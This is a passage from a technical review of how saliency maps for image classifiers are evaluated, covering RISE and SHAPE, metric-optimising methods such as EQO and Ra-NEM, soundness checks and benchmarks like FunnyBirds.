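Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that the failure they see occurs because networks learn correlations and cannot infer causes without guidance, and because pixels alone do not reveal causal features. This is a fair warning for anyone studying which features make an animal a rooster. It matters less for explaining why the network answered "rooster", because an experimenter who changes the pixels and runs the network again is intervening directly on the cause of that answer. They also still use causal tests themselves, judging LIME and SHAP by necessity and sufficiency in their work on drilling sites.

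### SHAPE and RISE put pixels in the same order

SHAPE and RISE produce the same pixel order when they use the same masks, even though they sound like opposites. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes RISE's value for a pixel as the mean prediction when the pixel is included. SHAPE's value depends on the mean prediction when the pixel is excluded, and with the same masks the two means are linked.

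Let $p$ be the probability that a mask keeps a pixel, and let $\mu$ be the average output over all masks. Let $\Delta(\lambda)$ be the average output over masks that keep the pixel minus the average over masks that remove it. Since a share $p$ of the masks keeps the pixel, $\mu$ lies between these two averages, at a distance of $(1-p)\Delta$ from the first and $p\Delta$ from the second. Therefore

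$$\text{RISE}(\lambda) = \mu + (1-p)\,\Delta(\lambda), \qquad \text{SHAPE}(\lambda) = f(I) - \mu + p\,\Delta(\lambda)$$

Eliminating $\Delta$ gives

$$\text{SHAPE}(\lambda) = \left[f(I) - \frac{\mu}{1-p}\right] + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\text{RISE}(\lambda)$$

The term in square brackets is the same for every pixel of a picture, and $p/(1-p)$ is positive, so a pixel with a higher RISE value always has a higher SHAPE value.

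This holds as long as both methods draw masks in the same way, every pixel has the same $p$, and the drop is a signed difference. The formulas describe averages over infinitely many masks, so a finite sample adds noise. The result still holds when the masks are smoothly enlarged, because the average mask value stays at $p$ for every pixel.

In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) had already proposed $\Delta$ as a saliency value in its own right, called debiased RISE. RISE gives irrelevant pixels the value $\mu$, which differs from picture to picture, and they wanted these pixels to have a value of about zero. Debiased RISE ranks pixels in the same order as RISE and SHAPE.

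If software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it, the RISE and SHAPE overlays are identical as well. Both methods compare masks that keep a pixel with masks that remove it, and they report the same comparison on different scales. The choice to measure necessity instead of sufficiency therefore can't explain why SHAPE's maps look worse than RISE's or score differently.

#### An example with three patches

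Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 if patches B and C are both visible, 0.4 if A is visible but B and C are not both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The table gives the exact values for two keep probabilities.

| Keep probability | RISE, patch A | RISE, patch B or C | SHAPE, patch A | SHAPE, patch B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.207 | 0.792 | 0.770 |

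RISE and SHAPE give the same order in each row. B and C come first at a keep probability of 0.5, but A comes first at 0.1, because B and C are then rarely visible together and so rarely have any effect. The pixel order in both methods depends on the keep probability, so two published maps can differ even though the methods are equivalent.

#### The undefined sign

Chowdhury and colleagues write the drop in probability with the sign "~", which they never define. They call it the expected "change" in probability, which could mean a signed or an absolute difference.

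Using an absolute difference hardly matters for a class with a probability of 90%, since removing nine tenths of a picture will seldom raise the probability further. But it can matter a great deal for a class at 5%. If masking raises that to 20%, the absolute difference counts the 15-point rise in favour of the removed pixels, although removing them helped the class. Maps for unlikely classes, like the one for "tabby", could then highlight evidence for and against the class in the same colour.

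### Where the differences could come from

Chowdhury and colleagues do not report their settings for RISE, but they say they used their 6,000 masks in all their experiments. If that includes RISE, the two methods should rank pixels in the same order, except for differences caused by noise and the undefined sign. Neither noise nor the sign seems likely to raise insertion on ResNet101 from 0.788 to 0.844, so Chowdhury and colleagues probably ran RISE with its usual keep probability of 0.5.

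#### The keep probability

A low keep probability $p$ helps when a picture contains redundant evidence. The earlier classifier returns 0.9 if patch A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise. A matters only in masks that hide B, so its average effect $\Delta$ is $0.8(1-p)$, which is 0.40 when $p=0.5$ and 0.72 when $p=0.1$. If the classifier instead needs both patches, A's average effect is $0.8p$, which falls from 0.40 to 0.08 for the same change in $p$.

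Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found an example of the first case in a photograph of several goldfish. They ran RISE on ResNet-50 three times, each with 32,768 new masks. The three maps never converged with a keep probability of 0.5, but they did with 0.1. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at least one fish almost always stays visible when the mask keeps half the picture, so nearly every masked image gets a high probability and the maps can't show which parts matter.

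SHAPE's low keep probability may explain its good insertion scores on ResNet101, since many ImageNet pictures contain redundant evidence. Running RISE with a keep probability of 0.1 would test this. If RISE then matched SHAPE, the table would be evidence about mask settings rather than about a new kind of explanation.

#### Noise from too few masks

Random masks do not cover every pixel equally often, and SHAPE is sensitive to this. Let $\hat{S}(\lambda)$ be the RISE value computed from a finite set of masks, and let $\bar{M}(\lambda)$ be the average value of those masks at the pixel. SHAPE's formula then gives

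$$\hat{N}(\lambda) = \text{constant} + \frac{p}{1-p}\left[\hat{S}(\lambda) - f(I)\,\frac{\bar{M}(\lambda)}{p}\right]$$

With infinitely many masks, $\bar{M}(\lambda)/p$ would be 1 everywhere and the last term would not affect the order. With 6,000 masks and a keep probability of 0.1, this ratio varies between pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.039 if each mask fully keeps or removes a pixel, and about 0.026 if the masks are smoothly enlarged. For a picture with a class probability of 0.9, smoothly enlarged masks give an error of about 0.023 on RISE's scale. The classifier affects this error only through $f(I)$, which sets its size but not its pattern across pixels.

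Whether this error is large depends on the picture. Hatakeyama and colleagues show one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550. An error of 0.023 would obscure the first map, because it is larger than that map's whole range, but would do little harm to the second. The comparison is rough because a map's range also depends on the keep probability and the classifier's confidence.

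Other evidence suggests that 6,000 masks may be too few. At a keep probability of 0.1, the three goldfish maps were close enough to count as matching only as the number of masks approached 32,768. At 0.5, even 32,768 masks produced matching maps for only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Brunke and colleagues chose the cutoff for a match, so the exact share means little, but they used more than four times as many masks as RISE normally uses on ResNet50. Petsiuk and colleagues also admit that RISE sometimes marks background noise because it samples too few masks.

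Coverage errors would look much like the maps that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, which have "splotches" spread throughout the image. The enlarged cells are about 32 pixels wide, so the errors form soft blobs of about that size all over the picture. If every picture gets the same 6,000 masks, the blobs also appear in the same places every time. This could explain why Chowdhury and colleagues call two of their maps "almost indistinguishable", though they may mean only that neither map shows a recognisable object.

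Noise can't be the whole explanation, because a map made only of noise would not be expected to beat Grad-CAM on insertion with three networks. Noise may spoil the look of the maps while leaving enough of the true order of the pixels for a good score. RISE's average scores are also stable, with a standard deviation of 0.0025 or less over three runs with new masks, so single maps can be visibly noisy while the average over many pictures stays steady.

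Three cheap checks would separate noise from information about the classifier.

1. Make the SHAPE map again with new masks. Blobs that move are noise.
2. For each pixel, divide by the share that the masks actually removed instead of by $1-p$. This makes the $f(I)$ term equal for all pixels and so removes the largest part of the coverage error.
3. Keep the masks but shuffle the classifier's outputs among them. The result is a map with the same smooth blobs and no information about which regions matter. If it scores nearly as well as SHAPE, the test is rewarding the blobs.

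### Can an unreadable map be faithful?

If the blobs pass these checks, the map shows something real about the classifier, and people's failure to understand it doesn't count against its faithfulness. Carter, Jain and colleagues give the best evidence for this possibility in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*.

They looked for small sets of pixels that keep a classifier's confidence high when the average colour replaces all the other pixels. They removed pixels one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the confidence least, and kept the last 5% of each CIFAR-10 photograph, about 51 of 1,024 pixels. A ResNet20 network trained on full photographs classified 92.5% of the photographs correctly from these pixels alone, the same as from the full photographs. It classified 10% correctly from a random 5% of the pixels, which is no better than guessing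 among the ten classes.

Four people then tried to classify the remnants of 100 photographs and got 19.2% right on average, compared with about 94% for people who see full photographs. Carter and colleagues suspect that this success came from colours, such as blue for sky. So the network responds confidently to patterns that people cannot recognise.

They found something similar on ImageNet, where the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. They included the edge of the plate and the table behind it for a pizza, bamboo for a giant panda, and pieces of sky for a traffic light. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise SHAPE for marking regions outside the great white shark in one of their photographs. But if a network can recognise a traffic light from pieces of sky, marks outside the shark are not evidence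 that the map is unfaithful.

Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful method should output such nonsensical patterns when a model relies on them, and that methods that favour sensible-looking maps may mislead people into thinking the model works as intended. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler similarly claim only that the pixels in their causal explanations produce the stated behaviour, not that these explanations are easier to interpret than others.

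#### What the small pixel sets leave uncertain

Carter and colleagues show that a network can respond to meaningless fragments, but this does not prove that it relies on them when it classifies a full photograph. A search through many pixel sets may find combinations that happen to push one network towards a class. The study's results give some reason to suspect this. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its remnants correctly, but another, which differed only in its random start, classified 25.8% of the same remnants correctly.

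They answer that networks trained only on remnants reached high accuracy on new remnants. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on 10% of each picture's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy. They take this as proof that the fragments are real patterns in the data. However, the search selects pixels that preserve one class, so the pixels' positions may reveal the class even if their colours do not. The earlier experiment, in which a network learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures from black-and-white masks alone, shows how much positions can reveal. Training a network only on the positions of the remaining pixels would show how much of the 71.4% accuracy comes from those positions.

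Faithful but unreadable maps are therefore possible, and perhaps common, but the evidence does not show that SHAPE's maps are among them. SHAPE averages over thousands of masks, so it is less likely than a search to depend on one lucky combination of pixels. But each mask hides about nine tenths of the picture, so SHAPE's values describe how the classifier treats fragments, which may differ from how it treats full photographs.

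#### Looking at the maps instead

*Poly-CAM* (2022) agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues. It calls visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing methods and warns against replacing it with deletion or insertion, because these tests are likely to produce unusual images. The warning is justified, but the weakness of deletion and insertion does not make visual assessment valid. A person who looks at an image of a shark and a map of blobs can judge whether the map makes sense to them, but not whether ResNet101 used the fin or the water around it.

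The two sides agree more than they appear to if we separate plausibility from faithfulness. SHAPE is reasonable evidence that high deletion and insertion scores do not guarantee a plausible map, although a user study would make that evidence much stronger. Anyone who needs maps that people can use has to test them with people. We don't know whether high scores guarantee a faithful map, because nobody knows which pixels the three networks used. To show that a high faithfulness score can be misleading, a map must score well and be wrong about the classifier. The SHAPE experiment shows only that its maps score well.

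## Optimising the score directly, and the checks that expose it

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, used an optimiser to search for the map with the highest insertion score, then looked inside the classifier to see how the map produced that score. Their results are stronger evidence than the SHAPE experiment that a high score can mislead.

### Building a map to win at insertion

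A pixel order changes in jumps, so an optimiser can't improve it by small steps. The method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), therefore uses soft masks. A soft mask $\alpha$ gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 shows the original pixel, 0 shows the fill, and values in between blend the two.

EQO makes five masks for each picture, which keep about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it. For the mask that replaces a share $q$ of the pixels, it minimises

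$$L(\alpha_q) = -\,y_c\big(\alpha_q \odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot r\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_{p\in P}\alpha_q[p] - (1-q)\,|P|\Big|$$

where $y_c$ is the raw score of the class, $x$ the picture, $r$ the fill and $P$ the set of all pixels. The first term rewards a high class score. The second, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.1, keeps the mask close to its required size.

EQO starts with the smallest mask and adjusts it for 100 steps. It then builds each larger mask by adding to the previous one, so the masks are nested like the images in an insertion test. The saliency map is the average of the five masks. A pixel fully visible in all five gets a value of 1, and one that first appears in the 50% mask gets 0.6.

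The search uses a new random fill colour at every step. The test uses a constant fill of 0, so the search does not tune the map to the test's exact fill. The table shows some of the results for 3,000 ImageNet pictures per network. FG-VCE, a recent method based on Shapley values, had the best insertion scores among existing methods.

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
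|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-VCE | 0.487 | 0.566 | 0.114 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.102 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.185 | 0.207 |

EQO has the best insertion scores by a wide margin, but the worst deletion scores of all the methods compared. Its top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the label when surrounded by fill, but deleting them weakens the prediction more slowly than deleting Grad-CAM's. EQO scores poorly on deletion even though its maps are fragmented, and scattered maps usually have an advantage on that test.

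Integrated Gradients has the opposite pattern, with the best deletion scores and the worst insertion scores. A report that included only one of the two scores would rank either EQO or Integrated Gradients first and omit that method's poor result on the other score.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would not have exposed EQO either. EQO's difference is 0.544 on VGG16 and 0.642 on ResNet50, compared with 0.386 and 0.424 for the best existing methods, because its gain on insertion outweighs its loss on deletion.

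Even the separate deletion score does not reliably expose direct optimisation. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, EQO scored 0.844 on insertion, against 0.596 for the best existing method, yet its deletion score of 0.184 was in the normal range. Extremal Perturbation, an older method that searches for a single mask, had a worse deletion score (0.243).

### A different route to the same label

An insertion test records only the classifier's output. Zhang and McMillan switched off internal features to test whether EQO's partial pictures produce the label through the same features as the full photograph.

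1. Run the classifier on the full photograph and record the class probability.
2. In the last block of feature maps (512 channels in VGG16, 2,048 in ResNet50), find the channel whose removal lowers this probability most, and set it to zero.
3. Repeat until the probability is at most half its original value. The channels removed are the ones that supported the original prediction.
4. Run the insertion test with these channels switched off throughout, and divide the result by the normal insertion score.

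$\rho$ is the share of the insertion score that remains after the channels are switched off. For EQO it is 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, and for the other main methods it is between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG16 left about 99% or more of the score for every method, so the drop depends on which channels are switched off, not on how many.

EQO's score therefore depends much less on the features behind the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. The name is slightly too strong, because a high $\rho$ shows only that other channels are sufficient for the label, and the original channels may still be active. Suppose the original channels add 3 to the class score of a photograph and all the others together add 1. If the others add 10 in an EQO picture, the picture keeps its label when the original channels are removed,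 even if those channels were still adding 3.

They also compared the activations in the last block with those for the full photograph. On VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO and 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. On cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of the activations and ignores their overall strength, EQO scored 0.34, but Integrated Gradients scored even lower, at 0.26. Integrated Gradients' partial pictures rarely restore the label, so their activations can be expected to look different. A large difference from the original activations is suspicious only when the insertion score is high.

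#### Drawing a class on a black picture

In one test, Zhang and McMillan started with an entirely black picture and used EQO to try to make the classifier predict each ImageNet class in turn, except the one it already assigned to the picture. An attempt succeeded if the target class ranked first among all 1,000.

| Network | Requested classes produced |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% |
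| ResNet50 | 97.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 100% |

This is possible because the fill value in this test is 0 after preprocessing, which corresponds to the dataset's mean colour, a grey. A soft mask over a black picture can therefore draw in shades between black and that grey. The black picture contains no evidence for any class, so any evidence behind the classifier's prediction must come from the mask.

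The test shows what the optimiser can do, but doesn't establish that it did the same on a real photograph. The insertion test uses only the pixel order and shows each pixel fully or not at all, so it leaves less room for drawing. Zhang and McMillan ran this test only on versions of their own optimiser, so there are no figures for Grad-CAM or RISE.

Together with the channel test and the deletion scores, it is still good evidence that the map is misleading. The insertion score is correct, since the chosen pixels do produce the label when placed on that fill, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on them in the full photograph.

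### A filter that keeps the network near its original state

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, leaves the classifier unchanged and restricts the search. At every step, the optimiser computes a gradient for each unit in the network, indicating whether the unit should become more or less active. ClipGrad sets that gradient to zero if following it would push the unit's activation further from its value for the full photograph.

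This strict version is called value matching. A looser version, inactivated binary matching, only stops the optimiser from raising units that were inactive for the full photograph. A third version, activated value matching, only stops it from lowering units that are at or below their original activation. The table compares the three versions on VGG16.

| Filter | Insertion | Deletion | Score surviving the channel test | Classes drawn on black |
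|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (EQO) | 0.729 | 0.185 | 79% | 94.7% |
| Value matching | 0.512 | 0.117 | 36% | 0.1% |
| Inactivated binary matching | 0.566 | 0.081 | 42% | 0.1% |
| Activated value matching | 0.557 | 0.080 | 42% | 95.2% |

The first two filters remove most of EQO's advantage but still beat the best existing insertion score of 0.487. This is some evidence that ordinary methods can be genuinely improved. The third filter has a good deletion score and passes the channel test, yet it can draw almost any class on a black picture, which is a reason not to rely on one check.

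Value matching kept activations closer to the original when applied only to the first four layers of VGG16 than when applied only to the later layers, and insertion was also higher (0.550 against 0.430). Departures from the original activations seem to start early in the network and spread.

#### What the channel test leaves open

Zhang and McMillan say their measures can rank methods but can't certify one, because no value of $\rho$ marks the point at which a map becomes misleading. They also say the result depends on choosing channels one at a time in a single block, on the stopping point, and on setting channels to zero, which may put the network in an unnatural state. EQO remained clearly the highest for all nine combinations of three VGG16 layers and three stopping points. When they replaced channels with their mean values instead of zeros, some ratios rose above 1 and were hard to interpret.

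The test also works poorly on transformers. For DeiT-Small, the test hid the picture patches that supported the original prediction instead of switching off channels. EQO kept 45% of its score, while two published transformer methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, kept 47% and 46%. Value matching reduced EQO's share only to 40%. On this network, the evidence against EQO comes mainly from the black-picture test, where the filter cut the success rate from 99.5% to 0.1%.

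Finally, they showed the problem only with constant-colour and blurred fills. Fills that keep the pictures closer to the training data might leave the optimiser less to exploit.

### Optimising the curves on purpose

Møller and colleagues optimise the same curves because they consider a high score desirable. Instead of searching anew for each picture, they train a second network to produce the maps. It reads the internal activations of the classifier, which stays frozen, and learns from 10,000 ImageNet pictures in this way:

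1. Produce a saliency map for a picture.
2. Add random noise to the map's values and sort the pixels, so that training tries out different orders.
3. Draw a random number $k$, keep the top $k$ pixels and replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise, choosing the fill at random.
4. Adjust the second network so that the classifier gives the original class a higher probability.

The insertion score is an average over all values of $k$, so the result for a random $k$ is an unbiased estimate of it. Ra-NEM's training uses six values of $k$ per picture. Once trained, Ra-NEM produces a map in 0.004 seconds, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE.

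Møller and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on another 1,000 pictures. Each score is the insertion score (with blur) minus the deletion score (with zeros). NEMt is an earlier trained network from the same group.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | Integrated Gradients, 0.456 |
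| VGG16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

Ra-NEM has the best average, 0.494, although it came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues report that the differences are highly significant, except for the leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients on the transformer.

#### Results on other tests

Three other tests were not part of the training. One measures how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. Ra-NEM had the best result, 0.152, against 0.362 for RISE. This result is useful, but a method could also score well by always marking the same region.

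Another test measures how much of the picture must be replaced with zeros, most important pixels first, before the label changes. On ResNet50, this took 17% of the picture for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE; on ConvNeXt, it took 21% and 44%. This result is stronger evidence because Ra-NEM's training rewarded only keeping the top pixels and didn't directly teach the network to find pixels necessary for the label. EQO, which was also trained for sufficiency, did badly on deletion.

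The last test replaces the classifier's weights with random ones and checks that the maps change. They did, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 between old and new maps. But Ra-NEM takes the classifier's activations as input, so randomising the weights scrambles that input. A network that had only learned to outline the main object from those activations would also pass the test.

#### When a single order can be best

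Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the score finds the best pixel set of every size if the best sets are nested. Let $B_n$ be the set of $n$ pixels that gives the class its highest probability. The condition, which they call monotonicity, is

$$B_n \subset B_{n+1} \quad \text{for every } n$$

It can fail even for a very simple classifier, such as the earlier three-patch example, which returns 0.9 if B and C are both visible, 0.4 if A is visible but B and C are not both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The best single patch is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no order can start with the best patch and also have the best pair in its first two places. The order BCA has the highest insertion score, 0.50, compared with 0.45 for ABC, even though it puts A last.

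Adding a patch never lowers this classifier's output, so the condition can fail even without the effect seen in the ladybug photograph, where extra pixels changed the label. Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who publishes a single map per picture assumes it, and that their method is still reasonable without it.

Even where the condition holds, the proof concerns only how well a set of pixels restores the class when a fill replaces the rest of the image, and EQO's maps are also very good at this.

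### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

EQO can adjust every pixel of every mask for one picture, checking the classifier's response 500 times, so it can use a pattern that happens to work only for that picture. Ra-NEM uses one set of weights for thousands of pictures and produces each map without first testing it on the classifier, which makes an accidental pattern much harder to learn. The gains on ResNet50 fit this explanation. EQO raised insertion minus deletion by 0.218 over the best existing method, and Ra-NEM raised it by 0.039, although the two studies used different fills for insertion.

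Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) support this account in *Learn to Rank*. They also train a network to optimise deletion and insertion, and warn that ranking single pixels would let it exploit fine-grained artifacts. They therefore rank square regions during training, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. On a vision transformer, the resulting maps scored 0.555 on ROAD, which was not used in training, while the best of three other methods scored 0.543.

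One of those other methods, MDA (2025), had already optimised the two scores for each picture separately, though on whole patches. Møller and colleagues had overlooked it and knew of no earlier method that optimised the curves directly.

EQO's search is dangerous because nothing restrains it, not because it works on a single picture. EQO with value matching also searches on a single picture, and it passes both of Zhang and McMillan's main tests. Schinagl and colleagues give an example where such a search helped. They retrained a classifier on photographs of sunglasses with a small white circle added, until it relied on the circle. A map network trained for the original classifier missed the circle at first, but up to five steps of optimisation on the picture and the new classifier moved the map towards it.

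The studies also differ in that Zhang and McMillan examined internal features and black pictures, while Møller and colleagues examined neither. So Ra-NEM's good results don't contradict the finding about EQO or show that Ra-NEM avoids the same fault. The channel test works on any saliency map and would be easy to run on Ra-NEM's. The black-picture test needs a method that can explain a chosen class, but Ra-NEM explains only the class the classifier scores highest.

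Work on text classifiers is similarly divided. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, searched for the ranking of words with the best combined score for removing and keeping words, and reached 0.720 against LIME's 0.649. They found little sign that the search exploited the model, since the result held up when they added noise to the ranking. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, instead altered the model so that it detected texts with missing words and responded to them differently. This raised one removal score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for normal texts.

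### A map should not be able to support a wrong label

The black-picture test is an extreme case of a more general check. If an explanation method can find pixels that "prove" a photograph of a bird shows a frog, its evidence that the photograph shows a bird is weaker. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* demonstrates this with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird. The classifier gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. A map made for "bird" had an insertion score of about 0.90, but a map made for "frog" still reached 0.71 for "frog". The paper attributes this to the positions of the greyed-out pixels, which can themselves carry a signal.

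It borrows two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. Let $p_a$ be the classifier's probability for label $a$ on the full picture, and $g_a$ the insertion score for $a$ of the map made for $a$. Apart from small thresholds that keep tiny probabilities from dominating,

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left\{\frac{g_a}{p_a},\,1\right\}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left\{\frac{p_a}{g_a},\,1\right\}$$

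Completeness is low if the map fails to recover the label's probability, and soundness is low if the map makes the label look more likely than it is according to the classifier. For each picture, the paper takes the worst value over all labels, then averages over pictures.

In one ImageNet photograph, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Two versions of the paper's own method differ only in how strongly they smooth their maps. For "desk", the rougher map has an insertion score of 0.70 and the smoother one 0.65, so the rougher map ranks higher on the usual test. For "desktop computer", the rougher map's insertion score is 0.29, more than twice the probability the classifier gave that label on the full image, and the smoother map's is 0.15. For this label, the rougher map has a soundness of about 0.45 and the smoother one about 0.9.

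The same trade-off appears over 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet.

| Map | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weak smoothing | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random values | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Weak smoothing gives the better insertion score but is less sound than random values. Researchers often smooth maps to make them easier to read, but these figures suggest that a better reason to smooth is that it leaves less freedom to find misleading patterns. Schinagl and colleagues' regions and ClipGrad's filter restrict the search in other ways.

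Soundness alone is easy to achieve, as the random values show. A method can also raise its soundness by returning the top label's map whichever label is requested. One published network does this, and when the paper's own method did the same, its soundness rose sharply with no loss of completeness. To detect this, the paper measures completeness separately for the other labels to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1%.

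The soundness score can penalise a correct map when a label counted as wrong has real evidence in the picture. If a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, the classifier might give "elephant" 95% and "zebra" 5%. Hiding the elephant could raise "zebra" to 90%, because the two no longer compete. A map that correctly marks the zebra would then get a poor soundness score. The paper leaves pictures with several valid labels for future work, so it is safest to test soundness on labels with no plausible evidence in the picture.

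### Checks to run before believing a high score

1. Find out whether the method optimises the score, or something close to it, and compare its lead with the usual gaps between methods. EQO beat the best existing insertion scores on ImageNet by 0.24 and 0.28. A lead of that size is a reason for suspicion.
2. Look at deletion as well as insertion. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a search that by default scores only the pixels it keeps. Scoring the removed part as well would require a second run of the classifier for each new mask, but a single deletion test on the finished map costs little.
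3. Include a fill that is not a plain colour, such as ROAD's neighbour averages, since EQO's maps came from random colours and still won with a fill of 0.
4. Add a little noise to the pixel order and score the map again. If the score collapses, it probably depends on a fragile combination of pixels.
5. Ask the method for maps of labels that are clearly wrong, first on real photographs and then on a black picture. Check that it returns different maps for different labels, because otherwise it passes without being tested.
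6. For a convolutional network, switch off the channels that supported the original prediction and repeat the insertion test. Do the same for several established methods and for random channels. There is no fixed pass mark, so the warning sign is a surviving share far above that of the established methods on the same pictures.

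## Checking a ranking against known answers and against people

Switching off channels can expose a map that exploits the insertion test, but it can't show which of two ordinary maps is right. That requires a standard from outside the test, and researchers have tried two. They have checked maps on classifiers whose important pixels they already know, and they have given people tasks to do with the maps.

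### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered cartoon pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can draw the same bird with any of these parts missing, so the test doesn't need to fill in a removed region. Half of the training pictures could also have parts missing, so a bird without a beak is a normal input for the classifier.

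Two of their checks correspond to sufficiency and necessity. The first keeps only the parts of a picture that a map marks as important and counts how often the label stays the same. The second removes those parts and counts how often the label changes. The table shows both shares for 500 test pictures.

| Method | ResNet-50, kept | ResNet-50, removed | VGG16, kept | VGG16, removed | Transformer, kept | Transformer, removed |
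|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| RISE | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Within each network, the two checks rank these five methods in the same order, apart from one tie. Deletion and insertion seldom agree so well. The two checks agree partly because a map that marks all five parts automatically passes both. Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalise maps for marking parts and background objects that make little difference. On VGG16, Grad-CAM leads both checks but scores 0.87 on this penalty, worse than Integrated Gradients at 0.97 (higher is better).

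There are no results from the usual pixel deletion and insertion tests for the birds, so we can only compare the bird results with rankings from other pictures. In the RISE paper, RISE beat LIME on both tests for ResNet50. On the birds, LIME beats RISE on both checks for all three networks, by 0.15 to 0.26. This casts doubt on the usual ranking but doesn't refute it, because RISE's coarse masks put it at a disadvantage when the important parts are as small as an eye.

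Checks against known answers don't give a single order of methods either. A third check removes one part at a time and correlates the drop in class score with the saliency on that part. Converted to an ordinary rank correlation, the results on the transformer are 0.58 for RISE, 0.40 for Grad-CAM and 0.30 for Integrated Gradients. RISE is good at ranking the important parts, even though it is poor at choosing the set of them. On ResNet-50, all three correlations are below 0.2.

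A network trained on cartoon birds may not resemble one trained on photographs. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the birds lack many real-world difficulties. They also tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. They argue that a method should at least be able to explain a model trained in such a simple setting. The birds are therefore useful for rejecting a method, but a good result on them doesn't guarantee a faithful map of an X-ray. Small differences deserve little weight, since retraining the transformer changed Integrated Gradients' results on the two main checks by about 0.1.

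### Making a missing patch familiar

A photograph can't be re-rendered with an object removed. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) instead fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs with missing patches, so that a missing patch would be normal input.

1. Divide each picture into 16 patches. In half of the training pictures, replace one random patch with zeros.
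2. Train the network on these pictures for another 30 epochs.
3. On test pictures, remove each patch in turn and record how far the raw class score falls.
4. Correlate these drops with the total saliency in each patch, and average the correlations over all pictures.

ROAR also retrains, but it needs new networks for every explanation method. Here one network works for all of them, and the position of the missing patch carries no information about the class because that position is random.

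The study also ran the usual test, which removes more and more patches, and the single-patch test without the extra training. The table shows where six methods ranked among the 19 given all three tests on ResNet-50.

| Method | More and more patches | One patch, original network | One patch, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, starting from random noise | 15 | 5 | 1 |
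| Grad-CAM | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 2 (tied) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zeros | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| RISE | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 5 | 6 | 12 |

Across all 19 methods, the published scores in the first and last columns have a rank correlation of only 0.37. The usual test therefore did not match the known answer, although it correctly placed Grad-CAM near the top. Higher scores are better in this version of the test, which suggests that the least important patches were removed first. If so, the result is better evidence about insertion than about deletion.

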